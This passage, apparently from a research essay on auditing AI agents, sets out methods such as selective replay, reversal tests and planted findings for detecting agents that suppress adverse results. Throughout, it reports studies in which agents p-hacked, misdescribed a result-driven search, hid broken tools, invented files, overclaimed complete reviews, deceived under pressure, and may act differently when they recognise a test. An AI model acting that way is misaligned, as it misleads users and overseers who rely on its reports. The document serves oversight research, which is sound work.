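3. Reset the agent, give it the original prompt with one subsample in place of the full data, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. Repeat this for many subsamples from each group. Let $a_1$ be the share of tail replays in which it does so, and $a_0$ the share of body replays.
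4. Use the two shares to correct the p-value.

Sorting the subsamples first saves money, because running the code costs almost nothing compared with running the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

If there is no real effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a share $u$ of all datasets falls in the tail. The agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis is then $u a_1 + (1-u) a_0$. The selection multiplier compares its chance in the tail with this overall chance:

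$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{u a_1 + (1-u) a_0}$$

The corrected p-value is the original multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$H = \frac{u a_1}{u a_1 + (1-u) a_0}$$

In words, $H$ is the probability of a p-value of $u$ or lower among the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis.

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of tail replays but only 25% of body replays. The overall chance of choosing that analysis is 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.25, or 0.2605. The multiplier is 0.60/0.2605, or 2.3, and the corrected p-value is 0.069, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

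The subsamples have to look like real data, because an agent can react to anything in its files. The researchers drew them without replacement, since duplicate rows might change an agent's behaviour. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers therefore changed the numbers in the codebook too.

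### Simulations and two applications

The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test fixed in advance would give a significant result on about 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

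Selective replay with 640 replays per dataset reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate to 5.1%. The agent chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of tail replays but only 0.31% of body replays. The correction reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9% on data from three published economics studies, which the researchers had altered so that the treatment had no effect.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the replay test rejected the agent's null hypothesis 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. On 19 of 99 datasets without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method gave no estimate.

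The researchers then applied the method to two real questions, with GPT-6-Luna as the analyst. The first, studied with survey data from 46 countries, was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The second was how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected fast-food employment.

| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Same analysis chosen in tail replays | 15.8% | 12.6% |
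| Same analysis chosen in body replays | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Selection multiplier | 2.42 | 1.72 |
| Reported p-value | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.030 | 0.043 |

Both corrected p-values are below 0.05, so evidence of selection does not always overturn a result. However, the minimum-wage p-value is somewhat uncertain because it was estimated from a limited number of replays. Its upper bound is 0.052, so the result is no longer significant under the researchers' stricter test.

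### The assumption that the agent tells the truth

Selective replay depends on knowing whether two runs chose the same analysis, which is hard to tell from their code because the same analysis can be written in many ways. After each run, the researchers therefore use a fixed prompt to ask the agent for the statistical model and the hypothesis it tested. The agent then reads the original run's description and judges whether the two match.

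The paper calls the resulting assumption "Trust your agent". It requires that the agent's code compute the right p-value, that its description be accurate and that its comparison be correct. In the minimum-wage study, the researchers had the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol check the comparisons, but it still worked from GPT-6-Luna's descriptions.

This assumption is a serious problem when investigating suppression, because the agent's honesty about its own work is what is in doubt. The paper's own results give reason for caution. In the immigration study, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although it described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the simulations, agents often corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but none gave the corrected value as its headline result.

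The method also needs a prompt written without knowledge of the results, data that divide into independent units, and an analysis that the agent chooses often enough to measure. A request such as "find me something interesting" may fail the last condition. The agent must also select about as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data. This is difficult to verify, because a modest effect that influences the agent's choice in a sample of 2,000 people may be invisible in a sample of 200, however many replays are run.

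### The agentic bootstrap

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes the reverse experiment, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analyst. For the immigration question, the researchers gave agents a pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral persona and ran each persona 20 times, with 100 analyses per run. AI reviewers then removed the analyses with major errors, leaving 4,392 as a reference set.

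The researchers then ask how extreme a reported result $t_0$ is within this set. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn from it at random, the "m-value" is

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

A low m-value means that few reasonable analyses give such an extreme answer. Of 897 results that human research teams reported on the same question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. The whole reference set cost about $100.

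The main objection is that the answer depends on the reference set. *Inference after coding agents* points out that adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona could make a strongly negative result look ordinary, even though the result and the data stayed the same. The bootstrap's developers accept that the m-value depends on the software, personas and prompts. However, a second reference set built with a different company's model agreed with the first on 93% of the results below 0.05, so the choice of model may matter less than the choice of personas.

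Personas also seem to be losing their effect. When the selective replay researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

The two methods can disagree about the same result. GPT-6-Luna's immigration analysis had a multiplier of 2.42, which is clear evidence of selection, but its m-value of 0.23 was unremarkable. The equivalent for a root agent would be to give its subagent reports to several other root agents and see whether it omits more than they do. If they all suppress adverse findings, the agent being tested will look normal, so it is better to compare it with itself.

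### A reversal test for root agents

No known study has run the test proposed below in this form. The test reverses the direction of a single finding in one subagent's report and keeps all the other reports fixed.

1. Take the stored reports from a finished run and choose a finding on a matter that only one subagent examined.
2. Write a reversed version with the same length, level of detail, apparent quality and source.
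3. Reset the root agent to the point just before it read the reports. Run it many times with each version, using the same instructions and the same order of reports.
4. Have someone else check whether each final report includes the finding, under rules fixed in advance.
5. Compare the two inclusion rates.

The first step matters because root agents may drop rare findings whichever conclusion they support. If the investigator changed "40 records missing" to "0 records missing", the finding would change from one of three alarms to one of ten clean checks, so its rarity would change along with its direction. Search speed avoids this problem if only one subagent measured it. Suppose that the root agent recommends the migration in every replay, with these invented results:

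| Version of the finding | Replays | Final reports that include it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| "Average search time fell from 100 to 80 milliseconds" | 100 | 84 |
| "Average search time rose from 80 to 100 milliseconds" | 100 | 55 |

The selection ratio is 55/84, or 0.65. The quality of the subagent's work can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both versions. A difference in importance might, but a company normally has more reason to care about a slowdown than a speed-up, so a careful root agent might have a ratio somewhat above 1.

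The source must stay the same because models treat identical words differently depending on who seems to have written them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved the same wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. Orchestrators can also be slow to drop a subagent they have chosen. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the orchestrator rarely took work away from a subagent when evidence contradicted it.

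Reversing a finding can also change the root agent's conclusion. If slower searches led it to advise against the migration, the finding would support its conclusion, and the comparison would no longer be between an adverse and a favourable finding. Removing those replays would bias the result, because they are the ones in which the root agent took the adverse finding most seriously. The investigator should instead choose findings too minor to change the conclusion, and report how often it changed anyway.

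For a major finding, the investigator can test the conclusion directly by deleting the report and rerunning the root agent. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a similar method with search agents. It removes one document from a list of results, replays the agent from that step and attributes any later difference to the missing document.

### What carries over from selective replay

Like selective replay, the reversal test holds the agent and its instructions fixed, changes the input and counts how often the agent makes the same choice. Neither method requires a theory of how the agent decides. The standard formulas for the uncertainty of two proportions still apply, as long as each replay is a fresh run. The nearest equivalent of the selection ratio in selective replay is $a_0/a_1$, which was 0.41 in the immigration study.

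The corrected p-value can't be applied to a root agent's verdict. Its formula relies on p-values being evenly spread when there is no effect, which gives the tail its weight of $u$, and a verdict such as "no records lost" has no such distribution. The reversal test can therefore estimate how strongly a root agent selects but can't correct its conclusion. Subsampling can't be applied either, because a root agent may have only twelve reports, and leaving some out would change the task.

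On the other hand, two of the most doubtful assumptions become unnecessary. The replays use the full set of reports, so nobody has to assume that the root agent behaves the same way on a smaller set. The investigator also wrote the finding and knows what to look for, so the test doesn't rely on the root agent describing its own work truthfully.

Replaying one task, even many times, reveals little about other tasks. Replaying each version 10 times on each of 20 tasks would be more informative than replaying each version 200 times on one task.

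### Keeping the replays comparable

The investigator should replay the root agent from stored reports instead of rerunning the whole system. As *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) explains, the upstream models would write different reports in a full rerun, and those differences could change the outcome. The paper's design freezes the run up to the step of interest and continues it in three versions: intact, altered and restored.

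Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed, because the saved files left out the position of the random number generator. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error.

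Commercial models also add randomness. When the researchers sent a hosted model four identical requests with the same random seed, they got four different responses. A single pair of replays is therefore not reliable evidence, and the investigator has to compare rates over many replays.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo to account for chance and the effects of restarting. It replays the agent's original action and the changed action five times each through the same procedure, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the changed action's. A reversal test could also include a reworded finding with the same meaning, such as "Searches took 100 milliseconds on average, up from 80". If rewording alone changed the inclusion rate, the investigator could not attribute the whole gap to direction.

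### The closest existing experiment

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models in the role of a senior agent that reads other people's material and writes the decision or report. They prepared the material in advance, changed one aspect of it and compared the results across 12,392 runs in three settings.

In the first setting, agents decided whether to accept 118 real conference papers. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. This increase disappeared when the prompt listed the agent's duties, including a warning against just counting votes.

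The second setting comes closest to measuring a selection ratio. Agents wrote reports on British parliamentary inquiries, using written evidence that included one claim from a witness on each side. They cited the claim that agreed with the inquiry's recorded position 50% of the time and the opposing claim 41% of the time, a ratio of about 0.82. But the recorded position was not necessarily the agent's own conclusion. The two claims also came from different witnesses, so one may have been stronger, and reversing the claims would have shown whether that explained the difference.

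The agents also tended to make the evidence sound firmer than it was. Each claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample, and the agents omitted both for 47% of the claims they cited. The rate was similar on the two sides. It is uncertain, because three human annotators' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%.

In the third setting, the researchers planted a false fact about a court case in one lawyer's argument and left the correct version in the case record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. The agents may have checked the record, or they may have remembered the case, since all the cases were real.

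### Planted findings

Planting known errors is an old technique in software inspection, where it is called error seeding. Someone hides $S$ errors in a program before reviewers inspect it. If the reviewers find $s$ of those and $n$ genuine errors, the estimated total number of genuine errors is

$$N = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

For example, if reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 genuine ones, the program probably had about 40 genuine errors, so about 10 remain. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones.

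Another proposal is to test a root agent in the same way, by adding findings of known content to its subagents' reports. The investigator should pair each favourable finding with an adverse one of equal quality and length, then choose at random which of the two to add to each run and where to put it. The investigator should keep the list of planted findings in a file that the root agent can't read.

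Suppose an investigator plants one finding in each of 60 runs, half favourable and half adverse, and the root agent passes on 27 of the 30 favourable findings (90%) and 17 of the 30 adverse ones (57%). The selection ratio is 17/27, or 0.63. A gap this large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but with only 60 planted findings the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88. The three missing favourable findings suggest that ordinary loss is about 10%.

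The error-seeding formula can also be used to estimate how many genuine findings are missing. If the final reports from those runs contain 34 genuine adverse findings, the subagents probably returned about 34 × 30/17, or 60, and the root agent left out about 26. An investigator with the full record can instead count the genuine findings the subagents returned. If the count is very different from 60, the planted findings were probably easier or harder to drop than the genuine ones.

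A planted finding must not contradict anything else the root agent can check, because correcting a false finding is legitimate filtering, not suppression. When Xie and colleagues planted false facts in court arguments, Claude Opus 5 explicitly corrected them in 53% of its rulings, and in 84% when the prompt listed a judge's duties.

### Cost, realism and damage to real work

Replaying only the final step is fairly cheap, because the subagents don't have to run again. The runs in Xie and colleagues' main experiment cost about $3,000 in total, or 24 cents each. At that price, ten replays of each version on twenty tasks would cost about $100. Replays would cost much more if the root agent had to read hundreds of long reports. Someone also has to write the reversed findings and check the final reports.

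Writing the planted findings well may be the harder part. Xie and colleagues processed 469 parliamentary inquiries and found a suitable pair of opposing claims in only 132. A reversed finding can also clash with other evidence. If the investigator changes a subagent's report but not its tool log, a root agent that opens the log will see the contradiction. A root agent that can query the real database may also discover that searches did not slow down. The replays should therefore have no access to live systems, or the investigator should alter every place where the result appears.

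Planting findings in a live run can harm real work, whereas replaying stored reports does not. In the migration example, a planted report of lost records could stop a safe migration, and a planted clean check could contribute to a dangerous one being approved. Deleting the planted sentence from the final report is not enough, because the root agent may already have changed its conclusion or ordered more checks in response. It is safer to plant findings in a copy of the run and give the user the final report from the untouched original.

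The results may also no longer hold after the provider changes the model. The persona effect, for example, disappeared between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5. Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model. When Xie and colleagues listed the agent's duties in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept at least one limitation on 27% of cited claims in one harness and 69% in another, on the same 20 difficult inquiries. An investigator should test the exact combination of model, prompt and harness that users have, and repeat the test after every change.

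### Root agents that recognise a test

A root agent that realises it is being tested might report adverse findings more faithfully than usual, and models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use. The models distinguished the two with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so models released since then may be better still.

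A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real ones by examining the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. Li and colleagues therefore treat what models say about being tested as a lower bound on what the models recognise.

Models that recognise a test don't always change their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection in the minimum-wage study, but it had named the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, which raised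 a similar doubt. The selective replay researchers disguised the data and ran the study again, and the multiplier was still about 1.

In a reversal test, a root agent that behaves better when it suspects a test will probably include more of the adverse findings, which narrows the gap. A clear gap is therefore more informative than the lack of one. Stored reports from real work with one number changed should be harder to recognise as a test than an artificial task. The investigator can check this by showing the same model both altered and unaltered sets and asking which are tests. If it does better than chance, the alterations need more work.

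## Selection that happens before a report exists

Most of the methods above look for findings that a subagent reported and the root agent left out. A root agent can also influence what its subagents find, and then its final report may omit nothing. Suppose the root agent in the migration example asks all twelve subagents to check only that the new database has the right number of tables. All twelve report that it does, and the final report includes all twelve findings. No subagent has looked for lost records, and the selection ratio can't be calculated because there are no adverse findings.

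A root agent can influence the results in at least six ways. Each has a counterpart in research and leaves a trace in the record, but each trace can also have an innocent explanation. No known study has tested these traces on a root agent.

| What the root agent influences | Counterpart in research | Trace in the record | Innocent explanation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Choice of questions | Comparing a new drug with an inferior one | Areas that no agent examined | The area was irrelevant, or the budget ran out |
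| Wording of assignments | Leading questions | Assignments that presuppose an answer | The user's own question presupposed it |
| Choice of subagents | Trials too small to find harms | Weaker models or smaller samples for the riskiest checks | Saving money |
| Repeated runs | p-hacking | More reruns after adverse results | The check crashed |
| Early stopping | Optional stopping | Work that ends just after a favourable report | The question was already settled |
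| Subagents' own filtering | Studies that researchers never write up | Results in a subagent's tool calls but not in its report | Subagents are supposed to condense |

### Questions that cannot return bad news

*Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* lists ways for drug companies to get the results they want from a trial. They can test their drug against a treatment known to be inferior or against too low a dose of a competing drug. They can also use too high a dose of the competing drug, which makes their own seem less toxic. A company that does any of this can still publish every result accurately.

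Language models tend to ask questions that confirm their guesses, even when they have no stake in the answer. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Falsify* with a puzzle from psychology. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule and proposes three more to test. If the rule is "increasing numbers" and the guess is "even numbers that go up by two", testing 8, 10, 12 can only confirm the guess, whereas testing 1, 2, 3 would refute it.

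All eleven models proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it, by ratios from about 1.4 to 1 to 7 to 1. Models that tried more contradictory tests found the rule more often. Among models that reasoned before answering, prompts that encouraged contradictory tests raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but one of the prompts made several of the other models worse. These models are well out of date. A test that fits the guess is sometimes the right one, because it can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule.

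One agent's advice may narrow a whole team's search. The only source found on this is *Good Science with Suppression* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a researcher's self-published web report on agents that shared notes while searching for solutions to equations. One agent posted that certain negative values tended to be numerically unstable and recommended starting with positive ones. This was true, but there were valid solutions among the negative values, and the other agents stopped looking there. In one replication, the team recovered after an agent happened to run an experiment near the neglected region. The report shows that true advice can mislead a team, but it doesn't say how often the advice had this effect.

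An investigator can look for neglected areas by listing what the user's question covers before reading the record, then checking which of those areas any agent examined. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* automates the second step for files. A program counts a file as examined if a tool showed the root agent or a subagent any line that occurs in no other file. This test is lenient, since one such line is enough.

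In that study, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose that files had been skipped.

A gap alone doesn't show which conclusion the root agent favoured. An independent rater could mark which areas on the list are most likely to produce adverse findings. If, across many tasks, the root agent neglects those areas more than others that are similarly important and take similar effort to investigate, chance and saving effort become less plausible explanations.

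### Assignments that presuppose the answer

The wording of an assignment matters because it may be the subagent's only source of information about the task. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, each subagent starts with no information about earlier progress and works from the main agent's brief.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much a suggestion in the question can change what an agent finds. They wrote 200 sets of short documents about fictional people and events, each with evidence for a right and a wrong answer. Agents searched the documents to answer either a neutral question or one in which the user said they believed the wrong answer but were unsure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows the drops, in percentage points, when the question included the wrong suggestion.

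| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which a search returned counter-evidence | Runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

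The counter-evidence often did not appear in the two GPT models' search results, and in those cases an investigator who searched their reports and tool logs for omitted findings would find nothing. It usually appeared in Qwen3-Next's results, but Qwen3-Next opened it less often. Haiku opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Part of the effect on the GPT models may be mechanical, because an agent that searches for the suggested name will mostly get documents that contain it.

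The suggestion came from a user, but a root agent is in much the same position when it writes to a subagent. Notes on earlier work can also mislead. After a history of failed searches, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an irrelevant history of the same length. The effect was much smaller in most other models. In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference.

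Pressure to succeed can affect the report as well as the search. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception in all three of its tasks when the instructions created such pressure than when they were neutral. In one case, the instructions urged the agent to report success, and it gave a deceptive account even though it recognised that it had not completed a required security check.

Telling an agent what to believe may affect its conclusions less than telling it which results to select. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex analyse whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs per agent and prompt. Telling an agent that it was a researcher who believed this hypothesis did not detectably change its estimates or verdicts. When the prompt instead told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted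 the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely moved. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%.

A root agent's assignments are in the record, so an investigator can show them to raters who don't know the final conclusion and ask which answer the root agent seemed to expect. Raters could tell from "Confirm that sample 11 migrated without loss" but not from "List every difference between the two copies of sample 11." If their guesses often match the final conclusion, the investigator should read the user's request, because the root agent may have copied its wording. Sending neutral versions of the same assignments to fresh subagents would show whether the wording affected the results.

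### Checks too weak to find a problem

A trial with too few patients will probably miss a rare side effect, and a check that covers too few records will probably miss a rare loss. Suppose that a migration loses one record in a thousand and each subagent compares 100 records. The probability that all twelve checks come back clean is

$$0.999^{12 \times 100} \approx 30\%$$

If each subagent compared 1,000 records, the probability would be about 6 in a million. A final report of "twelve clean checks" would be accurate either way.

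A root agent can weaken a check in the same way by giving it to a less capable model or setting a short time limit. It may also choose subagents for reasons unrelated to their ability. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* swapped the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, and orchestrators then obtained a risky subagent's response nearly three times as often.

The record should contain each subagent's model, tools and limits. An investigator can use this information to estimate the smallest problem each check was likely to detect, and to see whether the checks most likely to contradict the conclusion were also the weakest. Sometimes those checks will be weak because they take the most resources to do well. In that case, the final report should include the size of problem they could have missed.

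### Running adverse checks again

Rerunning a failed check until it passes resembles p-hacking. *Inference after coding agents* reports that its agents avoided p-hacking in some settings and did it heavily in others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the twelve migration checks comes back adverse with probability 0.3, independently on every run. The root agent accepts favourable results immediately. It runs each adverse check up to twice more, stops as soon as a run is favourable and keeps only the last result. An adverse result then survives only if all three runs are adverse, which has a probability of

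$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

The expected number of adverse results in the final report falls from $12 \times 0.3 = 3.6$ to $12 \times 0.027 \approx 0.3$, and the chance that it contains none rises from 1.4% to 72%. This takes an average of only 4.7 extra runs, and the record will contain about five adverse results.

Rerunning checks does not have to cause this bias. If the root agent ran every check three times and took the majority result, it would keep an average of 2.6 adverse results. The calculation also assumes that results vary by chance. If 40 records are missing from sample 11, a reliable subagent will find the same loss every time. Selective reruns are most dangerous when a fault is intermittent or subagents sometimes overlook it.

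To detect the pattern, an investigator can compare how often the root agent reruns a check after an adverse result and after a favourable one. The raw rates can mislead because of crashes. A subagent that loses its connection halfway through might report the records it never reached as missing, and rerunning that check is good practice. The investigator should therefore separate the runs that ended with an error, as in these invented results from 20 tasks with twelve checks each:

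| How the first run ended | Rerun after an adverse result | Rerun after a favourable result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| With an error | 34 of 36 (94%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Normally | 18 of 36 (50%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| All | 52 of 72 (72%) | 15 of 168 (9%) |

Errors explain a large share of the reruns after adverse results, but among checks that ended normally, the root agent was still ten times as likely to repeat an adverse one as a favourable one. Caution could explain this difference, since an alarming result deserves confirmation before a company cancels a migration. The investigator should next look at what the root agent did when two runs disagreed. A cautious agent would report both results or investigate the difference, whereas a selective one would stop at the first favourable run and report only that.

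Drug manufacturers face the same temptation when a product fails a laboratory test. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006), the US regulator requires them to investigate and find a valid reason before invalidating the failed result. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) cites a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories as a lesson about "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until the product passes. A similar rule for root agents would let a rerun replace the first result only if the record showed a fault in the first run. Otherwise, both results would go into the final report.

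### Stopping after good news

Optional stopping means ending a study when its results look good. The best evidence of how often people do this comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, though this estimate is disputed. They reported that, among the affected experiments, stopping this way raised the share of apparent discoveries that were false from 33% to 40%.

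The researchers could study when experimenters stopped their tests because the testing platform kept daily records. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, they had 76,215 days of data from more than 2,100 experiments. A record of subagent reports and their arrival times would allow a similar analysis.

If a root agent stops for reasons unrelated to the results, the last report before it stops should be favourable about as often as earlier ones. Suppose 70% of the earlier reports were favourable, but the last report was favourable in 36 of 40 tasks. If the tasks were similar and independent, chance would produce 36 or more favourable last reports only about once in 400 times.

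A root agent may have good reason to stop after a favourable report, because one more consistent result can settle the question. The pattern can also arise without any selection, because a subagent that finds missing records may spend longer investigating them, so an ordinary deadline will cut off more adverse reports than favourable ones. The investigator can let the cancelled subagents finish in a copy of the system and see what they would have reported. If their results are adverse more often than those that arrived in time, the final report was too favourable, whether or not the root agent intended it.

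### Subagents that filter their own results

A subagent may hide a problem without being told to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When no tool could open the file a task required, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. Some agents invented a file and presented it as the one they had been asked to download. Newer models may behave better, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

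The format the root agent requests can make this worse. Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats made concealment much more common. If an assignment allows only "pass" or "fail", a subagent has no way to report that it could not open the sample. Adding "could not check" as a third option takes almost no effort.

An investigator can compare each subagent's tool calls with its report, using the same matching procedure as for the final report. Most differences will be innocent, because subagents are supposed to leave out dead ends and duplicate results. It is more serious if a subagent leaves out a failed attempt to open the file under review.

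### Limiting the root agent's discretion

These tests need many runs and give ambiguous results, so it may be better to give the root agent fewer opportunities to select.

The simplest arrangement is a plan, fixed in advance, that lists the questions, the wording of the assignments, the number of checks, the conditions for a rerun and the rule for reaching a conclusion. It can also require the root agent to cover every area once before it examines any in depth, as bigsnarfdude recommends. If the system registers the plan along with the assignments, departures from it will be visible.

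A separate program should apply the plan's rule for reaching a verdict, because a rule that the root agent can ignore offers little protection. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to favour the hypothesis, 12 of its 20 plans contained no such rule, compared with nine under the ordinary prompt. The researchers see the missing rules as the main cause of the biased verdicts. But 18 of the 20 runs declared support for the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight with a rule did too. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan.

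A fixed plan also makes it harder to respond to surprises. If one subagent finds that all the missing records come from closed accounts, the obvious next step is to check more closed accounts. The root agent should be able to add such checks and state its reasons, but someone must then review the additions, most of which will be harmless.

A second commissioner, another agent or a person who orders checks independently, can ask questions that the root agent avoided. It should receive the user's question but not the root agent's conclusion. The results of telling agents to look for problems vary. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy after a wrong suggestion rose by 30.1 percentage points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate.

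A second commissioner can roughly double the cost and will raise false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a loss, twelve more independent checks of a safe migration have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A commissioner that runs on the same model as the root agent may overlook the same questions, since models' errors are correlated.

Adverse reports could also bypass the root agent and go directly to the reader. In the rerun example, the reader would then receive an average of about five adverse results instead of 0.3. This takes few resources and works even if the root agent is selective, but it would overwhelm the reader in a large system. With 300 subagents and a 5% false-alarm rate, each task would produce about 15 false alarms, and the reader would soon stop opening them. Sending only critical findings would help, provided someone other than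 the root agent decides which findings are critical.

Finally, a program can combine the findings by an explicit rule before any model writes the final report. In January 2026, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this approach on film reviews. A language model first recorded whether each review was positive or negative about aspects such as the plot and the performances. A program then chose the overall description $\omega$ with the smallest total distance from the reviews:

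$$D(\omega, \mathcal{K}) = f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

Here $K_i$ is the set of opinions in review $i$, $\mathcal{K}$ is the collection of these sets, $d$ measures how much a description disagrees with one review, and $f$ combines the disagreements. A language model turned the result into prose only after this step.

Having a program combine the reviews helped weak models most. A judge model scored how well the summaries covered the reviewers' opinions on a scale from 1 to 10. LLaMA-3B scored 1.45 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.89 when the program combined them. Qwen3-14B scored about 7.1 with either method, so a strong root agent might gain little in quality. An investigator still benefits, because anyone can inspect the program's rule and check that the program followed it.

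The choice of rule still matters. In the migration example, "no records lost" contradicts three subagent reports, and "records lost" contradicts nine. If $f$ adds up the disagreements, the program will choose "no records lost" and omit the three warnings. If $f$ instead takes the largest disagreement with any single report, the two descriptions tie, and averaging them gives a mixed verdict. For safety checks, it would be better to pass on the counts, nine clean and three adverse, and require the final report to include them.

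A rule that combines findings by category can only combine those that fit its categories. Aghaebe and colleagues chose seven aspects of a film in advance, and some reviews didn't mention all of them. If a system tracked only whether records were lost, a subagent that noticed duplicated records would have no category for that finding. An "other" category would solve that problem, but someone would again have to decide which of its contents the reader sees.
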